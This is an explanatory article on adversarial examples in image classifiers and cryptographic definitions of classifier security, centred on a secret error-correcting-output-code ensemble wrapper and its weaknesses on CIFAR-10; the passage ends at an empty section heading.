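# Computationally secure classifiers built by wrapping arbitrary base classifiers

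## What does it mean for a classifier to be secure only against limited attackers?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck" for a photograph. Many classifiers, especially neural networks, give wrong labels on inputs that someone has altered very slightly to cause the error. A classifier is computationally secure if an attacker with limited computing time, limited access to the classifier or no knowledge of some secret has very little chance of finding such an input, even though such inputs may well exist. The idea comes from cryptography, where most practical security is of this kind. Several research groups have tried to apply it to classifiers by building a protective layer, called a wrapper, around an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier.

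### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A training method produces an ordinary classifier by adjusting a model's numerical weights until its outputs mostly match the labels on many examples. The model receives each image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

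Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible change, which they computed by maximising the network's error. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The definition needs a limit on the alteration, called the perturbation budget, because anyone can turn a picture of a frog into a picture of a truck by painting over it. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget for images lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. If ρ is the list of changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the condition is ‖ρ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖ρ‖∞ is the size of the largest single change. Other budgets limit the overall length of ρ (the ℓ2 distance) or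 the number of positions that change.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter mainly because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each of an image's 3,072 values by a weight, add up the results and pick a label by the sign of the total. If the weights are drawn at random from a standard bell curve and the image's values are around one half, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the total typically lands within about 28 of zero. Shifting every value by 8/255 in whichever direction pushes the total the wrong way moves it by about 77, because the shifts all add up. That is nearly always enough to flip the label. The paper's fast attack applies the same method to real networks. It computes which direction of change in each input value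 raises the error, then moves all the values a small step that way.

### What the attacker can see

That recipe requires the gradient, which lists how fast the error changes as each input value changes. An attacker with white-box access sees the full classifier, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs for inputs it submits, so keeping the weights on a server and returning only labels looks like an easy defence.

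Hiding the classifier is a weak defense, because adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains its own substitute model, computes an adversarial example on it with full white-box access, and submits the result to the hidden classifier. The attacker can improve the substitute by training it on labels from the target. In each round, it sends a batch of inputs, records the labels, retrains the substitute, and chooses the next batch accordingly. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) estimate in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* that an attacker needs between zero and ten such rounds.

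Other black-box attacks don't use a substitute. They start from any input that the classifier gets wrong and gradually move it towards the original image, checking at each step that the label is still wrong. The same authors estimate that this takes at least 10,000 adaptive queries, meaning queries that may depend on earlier answers. Attackers with black-box access can therefore differ greatly in strength, so a security claim has to specify how many queries it allows and whether they are adaptive.

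### Existence and finding

For some mathematically simple kinds of data, even a better classifier will have adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) reviews results showing that when inputs follow, for example, a bell-curve distribution in many dimensions, small changes can turn almost every input into one that the classifier gets wrong. These theorems do not cover photographs or speech, whose distributions nobody can write down, but they make it risky to rely entirely on eliminating adversarial examples.

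An attacker can't use an adversarial example without finding it. If each value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 8 out of 255, it has up to 17 possible settings, which makes roughly 10^3780 altered images. Nobody can try them all, so every classifier would be safe in practice if that were the only method.

An attacker can use the gradient as a shortcut to finding adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies how well this works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, when the weights are random and there are two possible labels. Earlier work had proved that adversarial examples exist in such networks but gave no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single step along the gradient finds one with probability at least 0.95, and that the step is about as short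 as any successful change could be.

The argument is simplest for an attacker who moves continuously along the gradient. With high probability the network's output, whose sign decides the label, lies between −a and a for some constant a. The gradient has length at least C, and it changes by no more than C/3 within distance 2a/C of the input. Its length therefore remains at least 2C/3, so moving a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip the sign. The theorem concerns untrained networks with smooth internal functions and assumes an attacker with white-box access. Still, it shows that when adversarial examples exist, finding them can be very easy if nothing in the classifier was designed to make it hard.

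Encryption with a short key shows what an obstacle might look like. Two people share a secret key of 128 random bits and use it to encrypt a message many thousands of bits long. Anybody can test a guessed key by checking whether the decrypted message makes sense, because the message is so much longer than the key that wrong keys almost always produce gibberish. An attacker with unlimited time can therefore try all 2^128 keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and read the message. Garg and colleagues point out that every method that encrypts long messages with a much shorter key is open to an unlimited attacker. But a machine that tests a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, so the message is safe from every real attacker, provided that no shortcut exists.

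The same distinction gives two notions of robustness for classifiers. A classifier has information-theoretic robustness if adversarial examples within the budget are rare or do not exist, whatever the attacker's computing power. Computational robustness is weaker and requires only that no attacker within stated resource limits finds adversarial examples noticeably more often than some base rate, usually the rate of ordinary mistakes. The encryption that banks rely on has only this second kind of protection.

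### Tools from cryptography

The attacker in the example knows everything except the key. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the full method, and they keep only a short random string, the secret key, hidden. One reason is that a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked method.

They also need to define "next to no chance". A probability is negligible if, as the key length n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰ and every other fixed power of 1/n. The chance of guessing a key at random, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible. It is still larger than 1/n¹⁰ at n = 50, but about ten billion times smaller at n = 100. The definition suits attackers whose running time grows like a fixed power of n ("polynomial time"), because a negligible chance of success stays negligible when the attack is repeated that many times.

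A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, their lecture slides for an MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) give the example of modular exponentiation, which maps x to the remainder of gˣ after division by p, for a prime p and a base g. With g = 5 and p = 23, x = 6 gives 8, since 5⁶ = 15,625 leaves remainder 8. When p has 600 digits, a computer can still do this in a few thousand multiplications, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover x from the remainder in a reasonable time. Formally, a function is one-way if every polynomial-time algorithm, given the output for a random input, finds a matching input with only negligible probability.

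Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are far harder to find than to check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November that whether P ≠ NP was still an open question. People trust a particular function because attempts to break it have failed, and that trust can weaken. Another of Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's examples is the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic published a theoretical result on lattice cryptography shortly before 2 December. The company wrote that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which have extra regularity.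 Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures. The signer generates a private key for signing messages and a linked public key that anyone can use to check that a signature belongs to a given message. A polynomial-time attacker who knows the public key and has seen a valid signature on one message has only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature on a different message. An unlimited attacker can forge one by trying every possible string until one passes the check. Garg and colleagues built their wrapper on this difference between limited and unlimited attackers by attaching signatures to a classifier's inputs.

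A reduction connects a construction to the assumption it rests on by proving that any attacker who breaks the construction could be used to break the assumption. For example, suppose a website stores f(x) instead of the password x, where f is one-way and x is random. Someone who steals the stored value y can log in only by typing some x′ with f(x′) = y, which means reversing f. A fast program that breaks the login is therefore also a fast program that reverses f. If f is one-way, no such program exists, so the proof rules out all fast attacks of this kind without having to list them.

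A security reduction is only as convincing as the assumption it relies on. The signature wrapper relies on a strong kind of one-way function, a type of object that cryptographers have studied for decades. The construction of Shi and colleagues, an ensemble of binary classifiers trained on secret random splits of the labels, relies on a new assumption about how such classifiers behave, which they could support only by experiment.

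### Codes that survive errors

Both constructions also use error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to send data over noisy lines. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. A code is a small set of strings, called codewords, that are far apart in Hamming distance. The receiver of a damaged string looks for the nearest codeword.

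Suppose four classes get the five-bit codewords below. Any two of them differ in at least three positions.

| Class | Codeword | Distance from 11101 | Distance from 10010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 00000 | 4 | 2 |
| Dog | 11100 | 1 | 3 |
| Ship | 00111 | 3 | 3 |
| Frog | 11011 | 2 | 2 |

The string 11101 is one flip away from "dog" and at least two from every other codeword, so the receiver decodes it as "dog". The receiver can correct any single error in this code. The string 10010 is two flips from both "cat" and "frog", so a careful receiver doesn't choose between them. Of the 32 possible five-bit strings, 24 are within one flip of a codeword and 8 are not.

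A classifier can work the same way, with five binary classifiers that each supply one bit. If the bits match no codeword well, it can abstain by returning a special symbol instead of a label. An attacker would have to change several specific bits to turn "dog" into "ship", and changing only some of them tends to make the classifier abstain. If the code is secret, the attacker also doesn't know which bits to change.

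### Why a wrapper

A wrapper uses a base classifier or a training method without changing its inner workings, and returns a new classifier. Shi and colleagues, for instance, took an existing network design for CIFAR-10 and changed only its last layer, from ten outputs to two. Wrappers are convenient because when a more accurate model comes along, its owner can put it inside the same wrapper. They also make proofs easier. Nobody can yet say in useful mathematical detail what a large trained network computes, so a proof that doesn't rely on those details is more likely to be completed. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list similar advantages for separate safety filters placed around language models, which need no access to the model's internals and which a government could mandate. However, they also present a proof that fast filters of this kind can fail.

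Interest in hardness grew out of frustration with defences that kept failing. Attackers had defeated some defences based on special training by altering images in ways the training had not covered, and in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a number of others with more sophisticated attacks. That August the machine-learning researcher Aleksander Madry and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser both asked in talks what cryptography could offer. In October Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody asked in the title of a paper whether adversarially robust learning can "leverage computational hardness". Until then, according to Garg and colleagues, there was no provable evidence that hardness could help the defender. In 2019 they provided some with a construction for a learning task they had designed for the purpose, but they left open whether the same could work for a natural task such as recognising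 images.

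## What must a security definition for such a classifier specify?

A security definition for a classifier must specify what the attacker knows, which inputs it has to alter, how long it may work, and how often it would succeed anyway. Without these details, nobody can prove or refute a claim that the classifier is hard to fool. Cryptographers specify them in a security game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the system honestly. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, illustrates the usual parts with encryption. The challenger generates a key and encrypts one of two messages. The attacker sees only the encrypted text and guesses which message it contains. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the encryption counts as secure if no efficient attacker wins with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

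A security game for classifiers must specify more, because classifiers make mistakes even without an attack and it is less obvious what counts as a wrong answer.

### What the attacker knows and may do

Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, is the assumption that the attacker lacks only the secret key. For a classifier, this means treating the training method, the network design and usually the training data as public. Shi and colleagues follow the principle in substance, since their attacker knows everything about the classifier except the random choices made during setup. The principle also makes security measurable, because the possible keys can be counted, unlike the difficulty of guessing an engineer's design.

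The definition must be equally precise about the attacker's access. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a game for AI systems in general, with switches for the attacker's powers. Separate switches let the attacker see the trained model, tamper with the training data, add material to the input at the time of use, and submit queries. A security claim must then state which switches are on. In the games of Garg and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues, for example, the training data are untampered, so neither game covers an attacker who poisons them.

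The definition must also specify the order of moves. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models white-box and black-box attacks as games in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. It models transfer attacks as simultaneous games, which fits an attacker who computes the alteration on a substitute model. A classifier that is safe in the simultaneous game may not be safe against an attacker who can study it first.

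### A game with one random input

Garg and colleagues define their game for inputs of length n, a distribution Dₙ of labelled examples and a training method L. The attacker may change at most b positions of the input, although the definition also works with other distance measures. The classifier h outputs either a label or the abstain symbol ★.

1. The challenger draws a set S of labelled examples from Dₙ and trains a classifier h = L(S).
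2. The challenger draws one fresh example (x, y) and sends the attacker both the input x and its true label y.
3. The attacker submits queries to h, draws further examples from Dₙ if it likes, and outputs an input x′.

If the attacker returns the input unchanged (x′ = x), it wins when h(x) ≠ y. If it has altered the input, it wins when all of these hold:

- x′ differs from x in at most b positions;
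- h(x′) ≠ y;
- h(x′) ≠ ★.

The preprint gives the last condition as h(x′) ≠ x, which compares a label with an input. The x is a misprint for ★, which the explanation that follows and the later proof both use.

The adversarial risk is the best winning probability that any permitted attacker achieves:

AdvRisk_{b,s}(L) = sup Pr[A wins],

where the supremum runs over all attackers A with budget b and size at most s. Size is the number of logic gates in a circuit that carries out the attack, which serves as a measure of running time. Every query uses up at least one gate, so s also limits the number of queries. The queries may be adaptive.

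An attacker who always returns x unchanged wins exactly as often as h errs on ordinary inputs. The ordinary error rate is therefore a special case of adversarial risk, and the full adversarial risk can't be lower.

A training method L is computationally robust with risk at most R(n) if, for every polynomial s(n), there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

AdvRisk_{b(n),s(n)}(L) ≤ R(n) + negl(n).

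The preprint omits the plus sign here, so the bound reads as a product, but the proof uses the sum. A classifier with a constant error rate of 5 per cent could never meet the printed bound, because an attacker who changes nothing wins 5 per cent of the time, while the product shrinks towards zero.

### The baseline and the small print

R(n) is usually the ordinary error rate, but whoever makes the claim chooses it, so a reader should check its value first. With two equally common labels, a claim with R = 0.5 is worthless because a classifier that tosses a fresh coin for every input achieves it.

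Villa and colleagues measure how much an attacker raises a system's failure rate. They first run a completeness game with no attacker to establish the probability p of an acceptable result. The attacker's advantage is then Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p). If a system gives acceptable results 95 per cent of the time without an attacker, and an attacker makes it fail 7 per cent of the time, the advantage is 2 percentage points.

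The negligible term is harder to interpret for a particular product because, as *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) notes, it only has to be tiny for keys longer than some threshold. The owner of an encryption system can respond by using longer keys. The signature wrapper of Garg and colleagues also allows this, because it attaches key material of adjustable length to each input. Shi and colleagues, however, state their main assumption in terms of the number of classes N, and only for N above some unspecified N₀. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so its users can't increase N to gain security.

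A concrete bound avoids the problem by giving numbers, such as a guarantee that no attack circuit with up to 10^18 gates wins more than 5.1 per cent of games. Garg and colleagues consider concrete and asymptotic bounds equally valid. They chose asymptotic bounds because negligible terms tend to appear in reductions anyway and because these bounds keep the theorems simple. A concrete bound is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier.

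### Which answers count as wrong

The condition h(x′) ≠ y compares the new output with the true label of the original input. It is one of three conditions that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found in the literature. Here c(x) denotes the true label of x.

| Name | The attacker wins if | What a tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | No true labels |
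| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | True label of the original |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | True label of the altered input |

All three agree if the classifier is right about the original and the alteration doesn't change the true label. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after each colour value changes by at most 8 out of 255, so the choice among the three rarely matters for photographs.

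The choice of condition matters when a small change to an input can change its true label. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, the true label is 1 if the first three bits are all 1 and 0 otherwise, and the classifier follows this rule exactly. An attacker changes a string that begins 111 into one that begins 011. The classifier's output changes from 1 to 0, which is now the correct label. The attack still counts as a success under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions, even though the classifier makes no errors. No attack on this classifier can succeed under the error-region condition.

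The definitions can also err in the other direction by making a bad classifier look robust. Suppose the true label is 1 whenever the first two bits are 1, but the classifier outputs 1 only if the first fifty bits are all 1. On a random string, it almost always outputs 0.

- To change that output, the attacker has to turn every zero among the fifty bits into a one, which takes 25 changes on average.
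- To make the output differ from the original's true label takes 19 on average. A quarter of random strings have the true label 1, and on nearly all of these the classifier is wrong before the attacker does anything.
- To make the classifier wrong about the altered string, the attacker only has to set the first two bits to 1. That takes one change on average, and the classifier goes on answering 0.

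The same classifier has an average robustness of 25, 19 or 1, depending on the definition. Diochnos and colleagues proved bounds with this pattern and also observed it in experiments with two well-known learning algorithms. They recommend the error-region condition as the default.

But testers can seldom use it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that altered inputs usually come without labels, and adopts the corrupted-instance condition. The game of Garg and colleagues also uses that condition, even though Mahloujifar and Mahmoody worked on both papers. Shi and colleagues compare the outputs before and after the input is altered, but they require the original output to be correct, which makes their condition equivalent to corrupted instance.

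### Why abstaining needs its own rule

Garg and colleagues count abstaining (outputting ★) as an error on an unchanged input but as a successful defence on an altered one. Without the separate rule for unchanged inputs, a classifier that always outputs ★ would have an adversarial risk of 0, because the attacker could only win with an output other than ★. With the rule, the attacker wins every game by returning the original input x, since ★ is not the true label, and the risk is 1.

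Shi and colleagues, who write ω for the abstain symbol, handle the matter with two separate measurements in their experiments:

- true accuracy is the share of natural inputs x with F(x) = y;
- adversarial accuracy is the share of altered inputs x̂ with F(x̂) equal to y or ω.

A classifier that always abstains has an adversarial accuracy of 100 per cent and a true accuracy of zero, so adversarial accuracy means very little without true accuracy.

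Neither approach stops an attacker from forcing refusals. In the signature wrapper, altering one bit of a signed picture almost certainly invalidates the signature, so anyone who can tamper with the input can make the classifier abstain. Under the game's rules, this counts as a win for the defence. That may well be right for a door lock that calls a guard when the classifier abstains, but a car approaching a traffic sign has to act. Garg and colleagues use the car example to explain why abstaining is not always an option. They also give a construction that always outputs a label, but it works only for a learning task designed for the purpose.

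A security definition can count forced refusals against the defender. Villa and colleagues use a yes-or-no test of whether each result is acceptable, and their test includes availability. If empty answers to legitimate requests fail the test, an attacker who causes such answers wins.

### Fixing the input and hiding the code

Shi and colleagues fix the input x in advance instead of drawing it at random. They have in mind, for example, an attacker who wants to pass as someone else and has to start from a photograph of their own face. The classifier F must label x correctly to begin with. The attacker submits Q queries, all chosen before it sees any answer, and receives the labels. It then outputs an alteration ρ from the allowed set, and succeeds if

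Pr_Z[F_Z(x + ρ) ∉ {F_Z(x), ω}] > ε.

Z is the hidden code, the secret random table from which the wrapper builds the classifier, and ε is the success rate that counts as a break. The probability is over the choice of Z. The definition limits the attacker's queries but sets no numerical limit on their running time.

A guarantee for each fixed input x has an advantage over one that averages over inputs, because it must hold even where the classifier is weakest. In the game of Garg and colleagues, being defenceless on 3 per cent of images adds at most 3 percentage points to a classifier's risk. The risk can therefore be low even if an attacker's own face is among those images and the attacker can fool the classifier with it.

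The restriction on queries is a much more serious limitation. In the game of Garg and colleagues, an attacker can choose each query based on all earlier answers. The challenge of Shi and colleagues covers an attacker who trains a substitute model with one round of queries. It doesn't cover the standard version of that attack, which has ten rounds, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply to it. The definition also excludes attacks that use thousands of adaptive queries to move gradually towards the original image.

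The definition takes a probability over Z because any definition of this kind must include something random that the attacker's program can't already contain. Suppose a fixed classifier has an adversarial example x′ for a fixed picture. Then the program that prints x′ is a very fast attack, and a definition that covers all fast programs has to cover it, even if nobody knows which program it is. The random element is the code for Shi and colleagues, and the training data and test input for Garg and colleagues.

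### Publishing the model and hiding a string

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proposed a security definition for a stronger attacker in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, and revised it in 2026 with Struss. In the revised definition, even the learning task is random, since otherwise a circuit could store the answers.

The defender trains a model f and publishes it, together with a rule R that flags suspicious inputs. The defender keeps only a string called priv secret. It might contain the result of a coin toss that decides which of two published checks R will apply. The attacker studies f and R and replies with a batch of inputs. These can be anything, since there is no perturbation budget and no original picture to stay close to, so an answer can only be judged wrong by comparing it with the true label of the submitted input.

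The published model must have an error below ε on natural inputs with probability at least 1 − δ. In addition, for every attacker up to a stated size, at least one of two conditions must hold:

- Robustness: the expected error of f on the attacker's batch is below a bound s.
- Distinguishability: the rule flags the attacker's batch and a natural batch at rates that differ, on average over the training and the private string, by at least c.

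Flagging everything doesn't help the defender, because the flag rates for natural and malicious inputs would both be 1 and their difference zero. But the definition sets no limit on false alarms, as its authors note. A rule that flags 40 per cent of natural inputs and 90 per cent of malicious ones satisfies distinguishability with c = 0.5. So does a rule with the two rates swapped, since only the size of the gap counts. Gluch and Goldwasser's original version was stricter, requiring natural inputs to pass unflagged with probability at least 1 − δ.

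Distinguishability is therefore a fairly weak guarantee. The defender can detect a statistical difference between attacks and ordinary use, but many individual bad inputs may still get through. The either-or form suits the paper's theorem that every learnable classification task has either a defence of this kind or an attack that defeats all defenders of a certain size. An operator who wants to know how often a wrong label will get past the filter needs separate bounds on missed attacks and false alarms.

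### Checking a claimed break

If L runs in polynomial time and Dₙ can be sampled efficiently, the challenger in Garg and colleagues' game also runs efficiently. Anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can then prove it by playing the game. Garg and colleagues therefore call their definition falsifiable, a notion they take from the cryptographer Moni Naor.

Suppose a developer claims a risk of at most 5 per cent, plus a negligible term too small to matter, and an attacker claims to win 20 per cent of games. If the developer is right and they play 1,000 games, the attacker should win no more than about 50 and will very rarely win more than 70. Winning 200 would refute the developer's claim, even if nobody understood how the attack works.

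Running the security game as defined can take a lot of computation because each game starts with new training. For the ensemble of Shi and colleagues, a new secret code means training every binary classifier again. Attacking many images on one trained ensemble takes much less computation, but it measures the security of that ensemble, not the probability over Z in the definition. Nobody has an exact sampler for photographs, but Garg and colleagues accept a large enough pool of independently drawn examples instead.

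The choice of winning condition also affects how much work it takes to score a game. The challenger can score each game automatically under the corrupted-instance condition, because it already has the label y. Under the error-region condition, it needs the true label of whatever the attacker submits, which for images could mean asking a person every time.

Playing games can refute a security claim but cannot prove one. If an attacker loses all 1,000 games, the developer learns only about that attacker. The definition covers every attacker within the limits, including ones nobody has thought of, so establishing security requires a proof. An asymptotic claim is also hard to refute completely, because its defender can always reply that the winning attack used too small an n. A developer who states a concrete bound can't make that reply.

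## How does a secret random code turn any training method into a guarded ensemble?

Shi and colleagues build their wrapper by secretly and randomly dividing the classes into two groups many times and training one binary classifier on each division. Each classifier predicts only which group an image belongs to, but the pattern of all the predictions identifies the class.

### Output codes before secrecy

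The method is much older without the secrecy. In the mid-1990s, Dietterich and Bakiri gave each class a codeword and trained a separate binary classifier for each position in the codeword, as described in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They credited NETtalk, a 1987 program that learned to pronounce English words, with pioneering codewords as outputs, and traced the use of error-correcting codewords to a 1963 paper.

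They aimed to improve accuracy. One of their codes for the ten handwritten digits had 15 positions, and any two codewords differed in at least seven, so the decoder found the right digit even if three classifiers were wrong. On the NETtalk task, decision trees using an error-correcting code pronounced 74.3 per cent of letters correctly, compared with 70.0 per cent for a tree that chose directly among all the classes.

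This works only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Two classifiers trained on similar splits tend to fail on the same inputs, and a code can't correct many simultaneous errors. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore kept the columns of the code far apart, not just the rows.

Dietterich and Bakiri also found that it makes little difference which class gets which codeword. Five random assignments on the pronunciation task gave accuracies between 73.3 and 73.8 per cent. If the code is used as a secret key, a new key should therefore work about as well as the old one. For problems with many classes, they started from random codewords, which differ in half their positions on average, and then adjusted them to increase the distances between them. Shi and colleagues use the random codewords without adjusting them and keep them secret.

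### The algorithm

Let N be the number of classes, M the number of binary classifiers and r a threshold between 0 and 1/3. The training method, ML, and the labelled training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) are public. The owner sets up the ensemble in two steps:

1. Draw a table Z with N rows and M columns, choosing each entry as +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. Row Z_y is the codeword of class y.
2. For each column j, replace every training label yᵢ with the sign in row yᵢ of that column, and train a binary classifier fⱼ on the relabelled data.

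To classify an input x, the ensemble then does the following:

1. Compute the string of answers C(x) = (f₁(x), …, f_M(x)).
2. Find the class y* whose codeword is nearest to C(x), and call the Hamming distance between them d*.
3. Output y* if d* < Mr. Otherwise output ω, the abstain symbol.

One column might assign +1 to cars, birds, deer, horses and trucks, and −1 to the other five CIFAR-10 classes. The classifier for that column learns to tell these two arbitrary groups apart without being trained on individual class labels such as "frog".

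To keep the code hidden, the server must combine the classifiers' answers and return only the final label. If users could see C(x), one ordinary photograph from each class would reveal nearly the whole table. A single binary classifier on a secret split would be just as exposed, since ten photographs would reveal the split.

### How many classifiers must change their answers

Take N = 10, M = 1,000 and r = 0.1. The codewords for "frog" and "truck" differ in about 500 places, give or take 16. Suppose they differ in exactly 500 and every classifier is right about a picture of a frog, x. Then C(x) is the frog codeword. The ensemble will output "truck" for an altered version of the picture only if the classifiers produce a string that differs from the truck codeword in fewer than 100 places.

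| Separating classifiers that flip | Distance to "frog" | Distance to "truck" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 | 450 | Frog |
| 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 | 250 | Abstain |
| 375 of 500 (75%) | 375 | 125 | Abstain |
| 425 of 500 (85%) | 425 | 75 | Truck |

The attacker has to flip just over 400, or 80 per cent, of the 500 classifiers that separate frogs from trucks. It also has to avoid flipping the other 500, because each flip there moves the string one place further from the truck codeword. For other thresholds, the required share is about 1 − 2r.

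Forcing the ensemble to abstain is much easier. It takes only 100 flips of any kind, and fewer if some classifiers were already wrong about the original picture.

The large number of classifiers makes the outcome predictable. Suppose an alteration flips each separating classifier with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The resulting string is on average 200 places from the truck codeword, with a standard deviation of about 13, so a distance below 100 would be nearly eight standard deviations from the average. This attack therefore almost never fools the ensemble, even though it fools most of the separating classifiers. If the probability is 0.9, the average distance is 50 and the attack almost always succeeds.

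### The security assumption

Everything now depends on how often an alteration can flip one random binary classifier. Fix an image x of class y and a target class t. Let z be a random split that puts y on the +1 side and t on the −1 side, with a coin toss for each of the other N − 2 classes, and let f_z be the classifier trained on it. Shi and colleagues assume that for every allowed alteration ρ and every c > 0, there is a number N₀ such that

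Pr_z[f_z(x + ρ) ≠ f_z(x)] ≤ 1 − 1/N^c whenever N ≥ N₀.

In other words, the classifier keeps its original answer with probability at least 1/N^c. This probability can be called the resistance rate.

The assumption must hold for every c, which rules out a resistance rate that shrinks like 1/N. Such a rate would fall below 1/√N, the bound for c = 1/2. A constant rate, such as 0.3, would satisfy the assumption for large enough N, and the experiments test for such a constant.

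The assumption puts no limit on the attacker's computing time. The attacker chooses ρ before anyone draws z, and the assumption is that no allowed alteration works against almost all splits. The protection comes from the attacker's ignorance of the code, whereas a one-way function protects a solution that exists but is assumed to be hard to find.

The perturbation budget must also be too small to turn the frog into an actual picture of a truck, because every accurate classifier that separates the two classes would then correctly change its output.

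### The window for the threshold

Let δ be the resistance rate against the best allowed alteration. A random column separates y from t half the time, and when it does, its classifier keeps its old answer with probability δ. On average, the altered image's string therefore disagrees with the target's codeword in at least δ/2 of the positions. To block the attack, r must be smaller than δ/2.

But r also has to be larger than the ordinary error rate of the binary classifiers, or the ensemble will abstain on too many natural images. The two conditions together are

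ordinary error rate < r < δ/2.

If the binary classifiers are wrong 5 per cent of the time and δ is 0.4, any threshold r between 0.05 and 0.2 satisfies both conditions, as long as it leaves some margin at each end. If the error rate is 15 per cent and δ is 0.25, no threshold works.

The wrapper accepts any training method, but it protects only methods that can accurately learn arbitrary groupings of classes. These groupings can be harder to learn than the original classes. When Dietterich and Bakiri trained decision trees to recognise letters, a tree for one column of a 207-column code had 1,606 leaves on average, while a tree that only separated one letter from the rest had 242.

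The asymptotic version of the design is even more demanding because it lets M grow as a power of N and shrinks r in proportion to 1/N, so the binary classifiers would have to become more accurate as the number of classes rose. Someone deploying the wrapper would do better to measure the error rate and δ for their task and choose r between them.

Adding more classifiers doesn't solve the problem if their errors have a common cause. A strange-looking frog may confuse 300 of 1,000 classifiers, even if their average error rate is 5 per cent. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, analysed ordinary errors of this sort by adding random noise to each classifier's estimate. They proved that the extra error from independent noise falls exponentially as the codewords move further apart, provided that the distance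 grows fast enough relative to the number of classes. When the noise belongs to particular classes, so that all the classifiers share it, no code makes the extra error vanish.

The window also explains a surprising claim about adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on altered images so that it learns to label them correctly. Shi (2020), in *Cryptographic approaches to security and optimization in machine learning*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same wrapper, calls the ensemble incompatible with standard techniques of this kind. Such training usually raises the error rate on natural images. The owner then has to choose a larger r, which makes the attacker's job easier. (The thesis says that robust training tends to "decrease" the test error, but the argument only makes sense if it increases it.)

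That argument covers only one end of the window, so "incompatible" is too strong. Adversarial training might also raise δ. If it increased the error rate from 5 to 12 per cent but raised δ from 0.3 to 0.6, the window would grow from 0.05–0.15 to 0.12–0.30. These numbers are hypothetical, and Shi reports no experiment that measures both effects.

### Ten classes have only 511 splits

Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker can't try every codeword because the number of codewords grows exponentially with the number of classes, but CIFAR-10 has only 511. Each column assigns a sign to each of the ten classes, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Swapping all the signs gives the same split, so only 512 are distinct, and one of those puts every class on the same side and separates nothing. Dietterich and Bakiri had already worked out this limit as 2^(k−1) − 1 for k classes.

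An ensemble of 1,000 random columns would contain about 440 different splits, many of them repeated. Anyone with the public training data can train a classifier for each of the 511 possible splits, which is less work than training 1,000. These copies wouldn't match the hidden classifiers exactly if training starts from random weights, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same task.

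The attacker would still not know the table, but might not need it, because exactly 256 of the 511 splits separate frogs from trucks. The attacker could use gradients to search for one alteration that flips as many of those 256 classifiers as possible. If an alteration flipped 90 per cent of them and disturbed few of the others, it would probably also flip about 90 per cent of the separating classifiers in the hidden ensemble, since those come from the same 256 splits. That would be enough to pass the 80 per cent mark without any queries.

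With 100 classes, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ splits, too many to train a classifier for each. But an attacker can draw its own random code, train its own ensemble and look for an alteration that works against most of its classifiers. If that ensemble is large enough, the same alteration should work against the classifiers for most other splits. Having many classes makes the exact code hard to guess, but it doesn't by itself ensure that δ is high.

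### Testing individual random classifiers

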